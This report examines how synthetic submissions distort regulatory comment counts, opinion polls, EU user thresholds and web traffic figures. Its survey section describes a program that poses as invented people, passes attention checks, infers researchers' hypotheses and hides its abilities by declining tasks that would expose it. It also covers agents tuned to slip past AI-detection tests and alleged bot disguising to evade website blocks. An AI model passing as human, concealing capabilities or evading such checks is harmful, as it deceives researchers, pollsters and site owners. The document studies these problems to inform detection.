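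They also argued that OMB could not have a backlog of 450,000 unposted comments, and guessed that the true total was close to the roughly 50,000 already public. That guess was much too low. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, later found 164,654 posted comments, compared with a counter reading of 496,606. OMB had reviewed almost 165,000 comments by early September, which fits the number posted.

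A gap between comments received and comments posted does not by itself prove that someone inflated the count. According to the *Commenter's Checklist* from regulations.gov, agencies may decline to post duplicates, spam or comments from mass campaigns. The EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules with comment periods that closed between January 2025 and early September 2026, Marcum and Haddad found that the numbers of comments received and posted were close for most rules. The table compares some of the large gaps they reported.

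| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB grants rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | Large numbers entered in the box |
| Bureau of Land Management notice | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the test entry of 999,999 |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus Canada aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 | Unproven, but probably the box |
| Copyright Office rule on paying royalties | 91,510 | 0 | Unproven, but probably the box |
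| EPA rule on which waters federal law protects | 121,798 | 2,095 | One posted letter for each mass campaign |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September 2026. Marcum and Haddad established the date from archived copies of the site's code, which included the question at 12:15 that day but not at 3:14 in the afternoon. Six days later GSA changed the counter's description to say it includes unpublished submissions. GSA did not correct the old totals, so the counter for the grants rule still shows nearly half a million. Marcum and Haddad do not know whether their test prompted the change.

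The box had a legitimate use when an organisation collected letters from its members and uploaded them together, which saved the agency from handling each one separately. In a reply to Haddad and Marcum's post, a researcher who had audited all attachments claiming more than 99 comments between 2005 and 2020 wrote that legitimate organisations had not inflated their numbers. The researcher proposed letting registered organisations upload in bulk and asking them for a tax number, because they would otherwise send their supporters to the website one by one and fill the docket with near-identical comments. In August 2025, GSA had already disabled a tool that let advocacy groups pass on comments from their own websites, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025).

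The test submission added 999,999 comments to a docket with a single letter and no AI. Software that detects generated text would not have flagged it, nor would a check that its sender was a real person. The same error can occur without dishonesty. An association with 300,000 members could truthfully say that it represents them all, even if none of them had commented, and readers would then mistake the number of people represented for the number who had commented. GAO had warned in 2019 that users of comment websites could draw wrong conclusions about how many individuals had commented.

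How much this matters depends on what someone uses the total to claim. If every unposted comment on the grants rule was empty, 67% of the count was false. The claim that more than 100,000 people had commented would still hold, because its decision margin was 80%, but the claim that more than 250,000 had commented would fail, because its margin was about 50%. The direction of opinion among commenters was never in much doubt, because analysts judged it from the comments themselves. Roll Call reported that an AI analysis of 51,000 posted comments for Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication, found 94% opposed. If the rest of the docket is similar, about 155,000 comments opposed the rule.

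### What agencies take from comments

If agencies respond mainly to content, synthetic comments matter most when they change which arguments reach the agency. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this, with 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 30.6 million went to the FCC, whose 2017 net neutrality docket contained nearly 18 million fake comments. To limit the effect of mass campaigns, the researchers grouped near-identical comments and analysed a representative comment from each group.

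The study used language models to extract the separate claims in each comment and match them to provisions in the proposed and final rules. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments matched to provisions they had modified, and from 26% of those matched to provisions they had added. Another 11.8% and 32% of comments, respectively, made points that the agencies addressed in their own words. People who checked a sample of the cases that the model had labelled as direct borrowing agreed with 80% of the labels.

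These percentages cover only comments matched to provisions that changed. In the dockets where the researchers could compare both versions, agencies left 80,246 provisions as they were and modified 12,466. Shared wording also does not prove that a comment caused the change, since the agency might have got the same wording from its own lawyers or another commenter. Still, the results suggest that agencies do not simply ignore comments, and that a single suggestion can end up in a rule whether it came from a person or a chatbot.

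Spangher and colleagues then asked five language models how they would change the proposed rules in 558 dockets, and compared the answers with what people had written. Depending on the model and the instructions, only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a claim from a real commenter. Most of the rest made a different point about a topic that people had raised.

When a model and a person addressed the same point, the researchers recorded whether they took the same side. Most of the models agreed most often with government commenters, such as states and cities, or with industry, and least often with labour unions. GPT-4o mini, for example, agreed with 68% of the government claims and 38% of the union claims. Most of the models' claims match no human commenter's, so the models do not merely repeat what government and industry write. Human commenters also agreed with unions less than with other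 groups, but the difference was larger for the models. The gap for GPT-5, the most capable model tested, was only seven points, so newer models may favour government and industry less.

The models' arguments also differed from people's. About 30% of human claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 5% of GPT-5 mini's. Around 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and its arguments were rarely based on experience. Three-quarters of union claims were about safety, but only 6% of the models' claims were.

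Because these differences all run in the same direction, they produce bias as well as noise. If half the claims in a docket came from people and half from GPT-5 mini, with each group opposing the proposal at the rates above, outright opposition would fall from about 30% of claims to 18%. People who write independently make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but thousands of people who use the same chatbot may all leave out the same argument.

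The researchers asked the models for their views on a proposal without giving them a side to defend, so the low rate of opposition may not carry over to letters that people request. Someone who asks a chatbot to object to a rule will probably get an objection. When the researchers told the models to write as particular groups, such as a labour union, the side a model took changed much more than its arguments did, and the share of its claims that matched real ones rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. A comment that a chatbot writes for a union member may therefore take her side but omit the safety problem that worries her, unless she describes the problem to the chatbot.

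The same bias can enter when agencies read comments. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse them. A tool that favours procedural arguments when summarising a large docket could underreport safety concerns, even if people wrote every comment unaided.

### Dockets about AI

Early in 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a statement of the administration's priorities. It received 10,068 submissions. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the technology policy think tank IFP, attributed 9,313 of them (about 93%) to individuals. Around 40% of these individuals wrote anonymously or under an obvious pseudonym. More than 90% of the individual submissions were very short and negative and contained no substantive proposals. About 95% concerned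 AI and copyright, often the effects on artists. IFP identified 721 submissions from organisations as most likely to contain useful policy ideas.

The plan that followed in July 2025 contained nothing on copyright. Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with the submissions and found that it reflected organisations' requests for AI education, energy infrastructure and public-private collaboration. But it left out a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses, which many organisations wanted, and prioritised opposing "woke AI", which few had mentioned. The administration seems to have taken ideas that suited its existing aims. More than 9,000 individuals raised concerns about copyright without getting them into the plan, so another 9,000 synthetic submissions on the subject would probably have made no difference.

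The evidence that organisations cite may have a better chance of influencing officials. Tran and colleagues examined 40 federal dockets related to AI, which had received 13,698 comments. They excluded comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and some unusable files, which left 2,664. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Individuals cited the fewest. The finding about businesses goes against the worry that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. The study does not show whether the citations influenced anyone.

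Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, made up 41.9% of the research citations. Some organisations also relied heavily on their own work, with 38 commenters accounting for 55% of all self-citations. An official who counts citations could therefore overestimate the independent evidence for a position, even if every source is real and a person chose each one.

A long, individually worded chatbot comment with many references would pass the study's filters for short comments and near-copies. Its references would then count as evidence from the organisation or person named as the submitter.

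No one appears to have published a measurement of synthetic comments in these AI dockets. Tran and colleagues, IFP and IAPP do not report testing for them, and Spangher and colleagues leave detecting AI-written comments to future work. A high share of submissions on the AI Action Plan were anonymous, but this is not evidence of automation, because artists who criticise technology companies may have good reasons to withhold their names. The anonymity does rule out the South Coast district's approach of asking people whether they sent a comment, because officials cannot write to the some 3,700 people who gave no real name.

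## Opinion surveys: whether an answer comes from a person

A docket holds comments from whoever decided to write. A pollster instead tries to question a group that resembles the whole population, and reports their answers as that population's opinion. The report is accurate only if the answers came from members of that population.

### How panels recruit and check people

Most online surveys use a panel, a pool of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires. For a probability panel, the pollster invites people or addresses drawn at random from a list that covers the population. An opt-in panel accepts anyone who signs up, and members earn a small reward for each survey. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a report for the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, Mercer (2026) explains that this difference matters for fraud because nobody can volunteer for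 a random sample, while an opt-in panel gives people and organisations a reason to take as many surveys as they can.

Survey respondents earn small rewards. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid them $1.25 for a five-minute survey. They recruited through two websites that academics often use: Prolific, which manages its own pool of members, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Other samples pass through several companies. For example, CloudResearch supplied the 11,114 respondents for Mercer's report, but sourced them from a marketplace owned by another firm, Cint.

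Researchers screen these samples with attention checks, questions that anyone reading properly will get right. One might tell respondents to choose "disagree" on a particular line, and another might ask whether they have ever been to the moon. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding. A language model usually passes them because it reads every line and rarely misunderstands a simple instruction.

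Opt-in polls could be badly wrong even without AI. In a poll by YouGov and The Economist, 20% of respondents under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the question, only 3% of young Americans agreed, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. Pew has also found that 4–7% of respondents in online opt-in polls are bogus.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

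Attention checks rely on a broader assumption that a coherent answer comes from a person. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that this assumption is "no longer tenable". He built a program that uses a language model to answer surveys as an invented person with a specified age, education, income, home state and party. In most of his experiments, he put the same questions to 300 of these invented people.

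The paper's best-known figure, 99.8%, is the share of attention checks answered correctly. The program answered 20 checks 300 times each and made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts. If every invented person answered all 20, at least 290 of the 300 made no mistakes. The figure does not measure the share of real surveys the program could enter unnoticed, though it is easy to misread that way. Westwood did not try the program on a working panel, and to save time he generated most of the answers directly from the language model, without going through a survey website.

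Westwood then calculated how many synthetic answers it would take to change a close poll. He used seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 synthetic answers for the trailing candidate would have changed who was ahead, or roughly 0.6% to 3% of the average sample. Pushing the new result outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97.

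These numbers follow from how close the race was. In a poll of 1,600 people where one candidate leads by 49% to 48%, the lead is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate reverse it. Reversing a lead of 55% to 42% would take 209. Someone adding even 17 answers would also need accounts on the panel, and the panel would have to pick those accounts for that survey. Westwood acknowledges this, and says that surveys that sample phone numbers or addresses at random are probably immune.

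Synthetic answers can also bias a result when nobody is trying to change it. Westwood had the program take part in an earlier experiment that tested whether Americans are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy. The program identified the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84% of runs, and the effect was 22.2 percentage points larger than it had been with people. Westwood estimates that the program costs about five cents per survey, while a typical survey might pay $1.50, so someone using it only to earn money could unintentionally produce data that support the researchers' hypotheses.

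### The critics' case

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that Westwood treats three separate problems as one. In the first, a person uses a language model to help write an answer. In the second, software fills in a whole survey after a person gives it the link. In the third, software operates inside a panel, where it has to hold an account, receive invitations and take part repeatedly without anyone noticing. Westwood showed that software can fill in a survey, but his warning about polling depends on software operating inside panels.

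Critics say that passing one survey is very different from passing as a person on a survey panel, where a program would also have to build up a believable history. Prolific and CloudResearch keep records of each member's identity, devices and past behaviour, and they look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, compares the difference to robbing a piggy bank and robbing a bank vault, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

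Westwood published the code that generates the answers and reproduces the analysis, and withheld only the scripts that enter answers into a survey website, to prevent misuse. Rothschild and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they also complain that nobody can check his main claims because he withheld his code. They have a better point about a follow-up by Westwood and Samuel Frederick, which reported substantial AI use on a real platform. There is no sign that the follow-up used the standard methods for discouraging AI, so the rate it reported may be higher than a careful researcher would see.

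The critics have commercial ties. Andrew Gordon, one of the reply's five authors, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise it. They declare both ties. Litman's company, like Prolific, supplies survey respondents. Westwood is defending a widely publicised paper of his own. *PNAS*, which published that paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the five authors then posted it themselves.

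Litman and others argue that people are a bigger problem than software. Between 2018 and 2023, Litman's team studied MTurk workers with a record of poor answers. When shown pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as the eggplant, or brinjal, 96% of these workers gave the Indian name. The team then interviewed suspected bots by video and found people, many of whom spoke little English and were taking surveys for the money. Westwood agrees that rushing through surveys for the reward is probably still the most common kind of fraud. But in a poll of Americans, an answer from someone abroad posing as an American contaminates the results as much as an answer from software does.

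Both sides accept that answers that are too good can reveal that a respondent is software. Westwood's program got 74.8% of US state capitals right, which he calls unrealistically high for a typical person, and he suggests using such results to detect synthetic respondents. The program already hid some of its abilities by declining 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

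Other supposed signs of AI have turned out to be wrong. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots had got into one of their Prolific datasets because the response times looked odd. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, a reply by Chetverikov, compared the data with an offline study of a similar task and found no grounds for the suspicion. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this but also published videos of bots completing studies of the same general type.

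### How much AI there is in real panels

The early evidence came from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. In a study by Veselovsky and colleagues that Xu and Malkin review, an estimated 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model to summarise a text. Chatbots are well suited to summarising, so that figure is a poor guide to opinion polls. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that later work by Veselovsky's group found up to 24% of crowd workers using a language model even after researchers asked them not to.

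The best measurement so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by university researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026). They put 12 tests for AI into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents, and to respondents from seven online platforms. Some of the tests were useless because people often failed them. The researchers kept five that people nearly always passed and ordinary commercial agents often failed, and flagged any respondent who failed at least one of the five.

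Among people tested in person, 2.4% failed. The rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 11.8% on Cint Theorem, 14.3% on Clickworker, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41.0% on MTurk. Prolific's rate was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate. Each platform's sample had between 76 and 205 respondents, so the order of the platforms in the middle is uncertain.

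These rates probably include some people. A respondent alone at home may look up an answer or paste in text, which is harder to do in front of a research assistant. The tests may also have missed some software. Six outside experts each designed an agent without knowing what the tests were, and the tests caught all six agents. The tests never caught a seventh agent, whose designer knew what they were and could practise on them. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward. That would deter anyone who answers surveys for the money, but it is cheap for someone who wants to swing a poll.

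A larger study detected AI agents much less often. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or less on every other platform. Even the agents on MTurk looked like older scripted bots. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the flagged responses showed poor comprehension and consistency, whereas chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure when the researchers had them take the survey.

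Prolific paid for this study, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool it used. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. The trial used only five AI systems, one of them Prolific's own, so it is unclear how well the tool would detect others. Westwood turned down an invitation to join the project and said that nobody can verify its findings because Prolific has not let outside researchers use the tool. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, so its results may not hold for less carefully chosen samples.

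Neither study was designed to count people who get help from AI and then submit the answers themselves. Xu and Malkin looked for such people in July and August 2025 by recording what 250 respondents typed and pasted. They found signs of AI help in the written answers of fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific and more than 80% on MTurk. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, none appeared to. They could not independently confirm who had used AI, or distinguish respondents who had a chatbot fix their grammar from those who had it invent an opinion.

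*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed, even though the researchers had tried to deter this. These participants outperformed the others on the tasks by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted something. But people copy text for many reasons, so 45% is closer to an upper limit on AI use than an estimate of it.

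| Study | What it flagged | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for AI agents | 41.0% | 6.0% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |
| Prolific-funded study | AI agents, using Prolific's own tool | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Xu and Malkin | Signs of AI help in written answers | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| Keystroke study | Text the person could not have typed | Not tested | About 9% (Prolific) |

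Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies counted different things. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answer can fail Zhang and colleagues' typing test but would not count as an agent in the Prolific-funded study. The three studies that included MTurk all found it far worse than the alternatives, and MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. On Prolific, fully automated respondents seem to make up a few per cent at most, and people using AI help seem somewhat more common. There is less independent evidence about the other panels, and the higher rates Zhang and colleagues found there are reason for concern.

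All of these figures will soon be out of date. Xu and Malkin found no one using an AI agent that could operate a web browser, but they collected their data before such agents were widely available. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### Polls about AI

Many of the surveys that inform AI policy ask people what they think of AI or whether they use it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 members of its American Trends Panel between 17 and 23 February 2026, mostly online and partly by telephone. Pew recruits this panel by random sampling, mainly from home addresses. In the same week, YouGov asked 2,014 British adults from its opt-in panel about the use of AI in journalism.

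Pew says AI-generated answers threaten opt-in surveys but not its own. It has an interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning is sound for invented respondents, because nobody can enrol a thousand fake people in a panel that recruits at random. Random selection does not, however, stop a real member from having an AI agent fill in the questionnaire. *Who Answered This Survey?* distinguishes this delegation from fabricated accounts, and notes that a data check might flag the real person and miss the fakes. Delegation does less damage to a probability panel, though, because each member can spoil only one response per survey.

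YouGov's poll is more exposed. It weights its sample by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but respondents report these themselves, and software can report anything. Zhang and colleagues did not test YouGov's panel, so their work does not show what share of its answers, if any, are AI-generated.

Most poll questions are also multiple choice. The Prolific-funded study found that people used AI mainly for written or difficult answers, and ticking a box is quicker than consulting a chatbot. The rates of AI help in the table therefore probably overstate the problem for an ordinary poll. This reasoning does not apply to fully automated respondents, which tick boxes as readily as they write.

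Many findings about AI would hold even if a substantial share of the survey answers were synthetic. In a survey of 2,000 people in the UK, King's College London found that 43% expected to use AI in future and 26% did not. Those who expected to use AI would be outnumbered among the human respondents only if more than 17% of all answers were synthetic "yes" answers. Zhang and colleagues found failure rates below 17% on five of their seven platforms, and synthetic respondents would be unlikely to all answer "yes" unless someone had told them to.

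Bogus respondents distort estimates of AI adoption more when the use being measured is rare. They tend to say yes, partly because a yes may qualify them for more surveys. In *AI Usage poll results*, 60% of respondents said they had used AI to look up the answer to a question. If 5% of the sample had been bogus and had said yes to everything, the figure among real respondents would still be about 58%. But if 6% of a sample reported a rarer use, such as running an agent at work, the same share of bogus respondents would mean that only about 1% of real respondents did it. A company or ministry that read the 6% as early demand would overestimate it nearly sixfold.

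AI-generated answers would also distort comparisons between groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that when Pew tested AI-generated answers in place of those from real respondents, the synthetic answers tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some views look nearly universal. A poll with many such answers might get the overall level of concern about AI roughly right but misstate how much older and younger people, for example, disagree.

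Many firms poll the same election race in the same week, so an odd result stands out. Polls on AI often lack this protection. Westwood notes that polling on other issues is often sparse, which gives a single poll more influence on the news. Sparse polling also makes it easier to invent an entire poll. In October 2026 AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, condemned the fabrication of polling data after another organisation admitted producing fake polls.

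Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence that contamination can change survey results about AI. At the end of their survey, they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who had failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who had passed. The full MTurk sample averaged 2.33 and the people tested in person 0.86, so a researcher who used only MTurk would have reported far more acceptance of this use of AI. After they removed the flagged responses from both samples, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

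Dropping everyone who fails such tests can bias a survey about AI, because some of them may be real people who use a chatbot for surveys and sincerely see nothing wrong with it. They belong in the population and are probably among its keenest users of AI, so without them the survey will underestimate how many people use AI and how many approve of it. Mercer found that screening can do this kind of damage in an ordinary political poll. Trap questions improved the data somewhat, but matching respondents to a register of voters increased the error because it removed valid respondents.

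## Usage statistics: what counts as a user and as use

Surveys estimate how many people use AI by asking them. A company that runs an AI system can use its server logs instead, which record every request. But the logs show accounts, devices and requests, so someone has to decide how to turn these into a number of users and how much activity counts as use. In the European Union, the number of users can determine which rules a service must follow.

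### How the Digital Services Act counts users

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These duties include assessing the risks the services create, undergoing a yearly independent audit, giving vetted researchers access to data and paying a fee for supervision.

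"Active recipient" covers more people than "registered user". The DSA defines a recipient as "any natural or legal person who uses an intermediary service". According to ten Thije and van Hoboken's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA*, a recipient counts as active on a platform by posting something, or by seeing or hearing something the platform hosts. A person who looks at a coat on an online marketplace counts even if she has no account and buys nothing, and so does the trader who listed the coat. On a search engine, a recipient has to submit a query and see the results, so opening the home page is not enough. Providers average their monthly figures over six months and publish the result at least twice a year.

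A bot is not a natural or legal person, so it falls outside the DSA's definition of a recipient, yet a provider may leave it in the total. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients*, which its staff wrote for the first round of counting in 2023, providers that can identify bots or scrapers (programs that copy content from websites) "may discount such users". The DSA's preamble allows them to leave out automated users only if this requires no further tracking or processing of personal data. Ten Thije and van Hoboken point out that this condition is awkward, since a provider usually recognises a bot from its behaviour, such as visits that last a fraction of a second.

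Counting people once per device could inflate a user count as much as bots do. If a service counted every visitor once on a phone and again on a computer, 22.5 million people would be enough to reach the threshold. Providers should avoid counting the same person twice where possible, but the DSA gives them no right to track people to do so.

The staff guidance is not binding, and providers calculate their own figures. The European Commission publishes a list of the services it has designated, with user numbers "as reported by the provider", and does not vouch for the methods behind them. It can use other data when it decides on a designation, and the list marks the entries for two pornography sites, Pornhub (above 45 million) and Stripchat (below 45 million), as the Commission's own determinations.

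Other entries show how much the total can depend on definitions. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits, and one person can make many visits. The fashion retailer Zalando reports 74.5 million monthly users for its whole retail business but 26.8 million for content from other sellers. The narrower count would put Zalando far below the threshold. The staff guidance favours the broader count, because anyone who opens a shop that mixes its own goods with other sellers' will see both. Removing every bot from Zalando's figures would not settle which count to use.

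### The designations of August 2026

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox as very large online platforms. The companies themselves supplied the user numbers that triggered the designations (PPC Land, 2026). ChatGPT's figure covers the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. It includes only people who used ChatGPT's search feature, so it excludes someone who only asked ChatGPT to rewrite an email.

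Each count has a decision margin, one minus the threshold divided by the count, as with the AI Act's threshold for business users.

| Service | Declared monthly recipients | Excess over 45 million | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | 159.1 million | 114.1 million | 72% |
| Reddit | 57.2 million | 12.2 million | 21% |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | 1.6 million | 3% |

Comparing these margins with typical rates of bot activity makes sense only if the companies have not already removed bots from their totals. If Roblox has removed every bot it could identify, only the ones it missed can account for its 3% margin, and the comparison would exaggerate the risk. Neither OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page nor Roblox's equivalent states whether the company removed bots.

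Synthetic recipients hardly matter to whether ChatGPT meets the threshold. More than seven in ten of its recipients would have to be synthetic for the true number to fall below it. OpenAI declared 120.4 million recipients for the six months to September 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported, and 185.6 million for the same period a year later, which raises the share that would have to be synthetic to 76%. ChatGPT had therefore been well above the threshold for months before its designation. The dispute was over its legal category, and Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, describes a long debate over whether an AI assistant could count as a search engine. The Commission decided that it could, because ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web.

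Reddit's designation would depend on synthetic recipients only if it had about 12 million of them. That is a lot, but the DSA counts visitors without accounts, and a crawler that keeps changing its network address can look like many visitors to a site that fails to recognise it. The 21% margin is therefore less comfortable if Reddit doesn't filter out such visits.

The Commission's list gives Roblox 46.6 million recipients, 1.6 million above the threshold. If one in 29 were false, the true total would be below it. False recipients could include children's second accounts as well as bots. Roblox gave a figure of 48 million for the six months to 13 February 2026, which differs from the Commission's by 1.4 million, nearly as much as the margin above the threshold. Roblox describes its count as an estimate, warns that its methods may change, and uses a different method for the daily user numbers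 it publishes elsewhere. A modest change in method could therefore remove the basis for its designation even if the same people played its games.

A company can also lose the status, as Stripchat did when the Commission ended its designation in May 2025. The extra duties stopped applying four months later. A company just above the threshold therefore has a good reason to remove every bot and duplicate it can find from its user count. A company with three times the required number has no such reason, so bots are most likely to remain in totals where removing them would not change the company's status. Advertisers create the opposite incentive, because they value a platform more if they can reach more people on it.

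The Commission may still have been right to regulate Roblox despite the thin margin, because a platform with 44 million recipients creates much the same risks as one with 46.6 million. An error of that size would change which duties apply to Roblox but barely change an estimate of how many Europeans the platform reaches.

### Whether an agent is a user

Suppose a man asks an AI agent which dishwashers people on Reddit recommend. The agent reads forty threads and summarizes them for him in a paragraph. Like any other bot, the agent cannot be a recipient under the DSA. The man could be one, but he never saw Reddit's pages, and it is unclear whether reading the summary exposes him to information that Reddit disseminated "through its online interface", as the definition requires.

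Ten Thije and van Hoboken found a similar gap before agents were common. When a news site embeds a YouTube video in an article, it is unclear whether the reader becomes an active recipient of YouTube. The DSA's definition of an online interface includes "any software", which suggests that the reader counts, but its preamble excludes incidental use through links on other services, which suggests the opposite. A person who reads a platform's content through an AI agent is a harder case, because another company's model has rewritten what they read.

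If a man's AI agent visits Reddit forty times on his behalf, Reddit could reasonably count him as no users or as one. It could also count him as forty if it fails to recognise the agent and each visit looks new. The best choice depends on what the count is meant to measure. The agent may pass on a false medical claim from a Reddit thread, so he belongs in a count of people whom the claim could reach. If regulators are worried about a feed that keeps people scrolling, he doesn't belong in the count, because he never scrolled. A single total of active recipients cannot serve both purposes once many people read through agents.

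Counting each person behind an agent once comes closest to the DSA's purpose of finding services with a wide reach. The guidance already treats one person on several devices as one recipient, and an agent could be treated as another way of connecting. But Reddit sees only the agent. Unless the agent's operator passes on information about the people using it, Reddit cannot tell whether forty visits were made for one person or forty, or whether any of them also visited by phone that month. Businesses are a further difficulty, because a company that runs ten thousand agents is one legal person and, on a literal reading, one recipient.

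Website owners already argue about what counts as a user. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* reports that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for millions of websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its bots as ordinary browsers to reach sites that had blocked them. Perplexity denied this. According to *Some people are defending Perplexity after Cloudflare ‘named and shamed’ it*, some of Perplexity's defenders thought such visits were acceptable even against a site owner's wishes.

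Whether a visit is acceptable is a separate matter from how to count it, which depends on whether a person asked for the page.

### How much web traffic is automated

On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people in online traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". Bots accounted for 57.4% of traffic and people for 42.6% in the company's data, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). Prince had expected this in 2027 and attributed it to the growth of AI agents.

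The 57.4% was a share of requests for HTML, the files that contain the text and structure of web pages. When Cloudflare counts every kind of request, people still make far more of them than bots do. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on the same Cloudflare data, puts the bots' share of all requests at 34.8% in June and 35.5% in the third quarter. On 20 May, two weeks before Prince's announcement, Cloudflare (2026) added an option to its public chart to show the split for web pages alone.

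The two shares differ because a person's browser fetches much more than the page itself. Suppose people open 100 pages, and each page loads 20 other files, such as images and scripts, for a total of 2,100 requests. A crawler that fetches only the pages themselves requests 135 of them. It accounts for 57% of page requests (135 out of 235) but only 6% of all requests (135 out of 2,235). The real gap is smaller because many bots also fetch images and data.

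Bots had already made most of the requests on this measure before June 2026. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) sorted requests for HTML into those from people, AI bots, Google's main crawler and other bots. According to PPC Land, people made 43.5% of them, which leaves 56.5% for bots, about a point below the share that Prince announced as a first. Search Engine Journal put the human share at 47% on 2 December 2025. Cloudflare's methods may have changed between the review and Prince's announcement.

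The role of agents is less clear than Prince suggested. *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, argues that he ignored the all-traffic figure and blamed agents for what was mostly scraping to train models. TechnologyChecker's breakdown supports the second point. In the third quarter of 2026, about 48% of crawling by AI bots was for training and 39% had mixed purposes, while only 3.7% was fetching triggered by a user. These data do not show that Prince lied, and they may undercount agents, because an agent that operates an ordinary browser can pass for a person.

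The French technology group Thales (2026) found that automated traffic made up 53% of the web traffic it observed in 2025. It classed 40% of all traffic as bad bots and 13% as harmless ones. TechnologyChecker attributes the high total partly to the fact that Thales defends login pages, checkouts and the interfaces through which programs exchange data, all of which attract attackers.

HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots and fraud, reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives that figure alongside the company's finding that crawlers gathering training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. Agent traffic multiplied almost 80 times, but the growth rate alone doesn't show how much of it there is. If agents had made one in every 10,000 requests and other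 traffic stayed the same, they would now make about 80 in every 10,000, which is still less than 1%.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages, June 2026 | 57.4% from bots |
| Cloudflare data, via TechnologyChecker | All web requests, July to September 2026 | 35.5% from bots |
| Thales | Web traffic the company observed, 2025 | 53% automated |
| HUMAN Security | Traffic from AI agents that take actions | Up 7,851% in a year |

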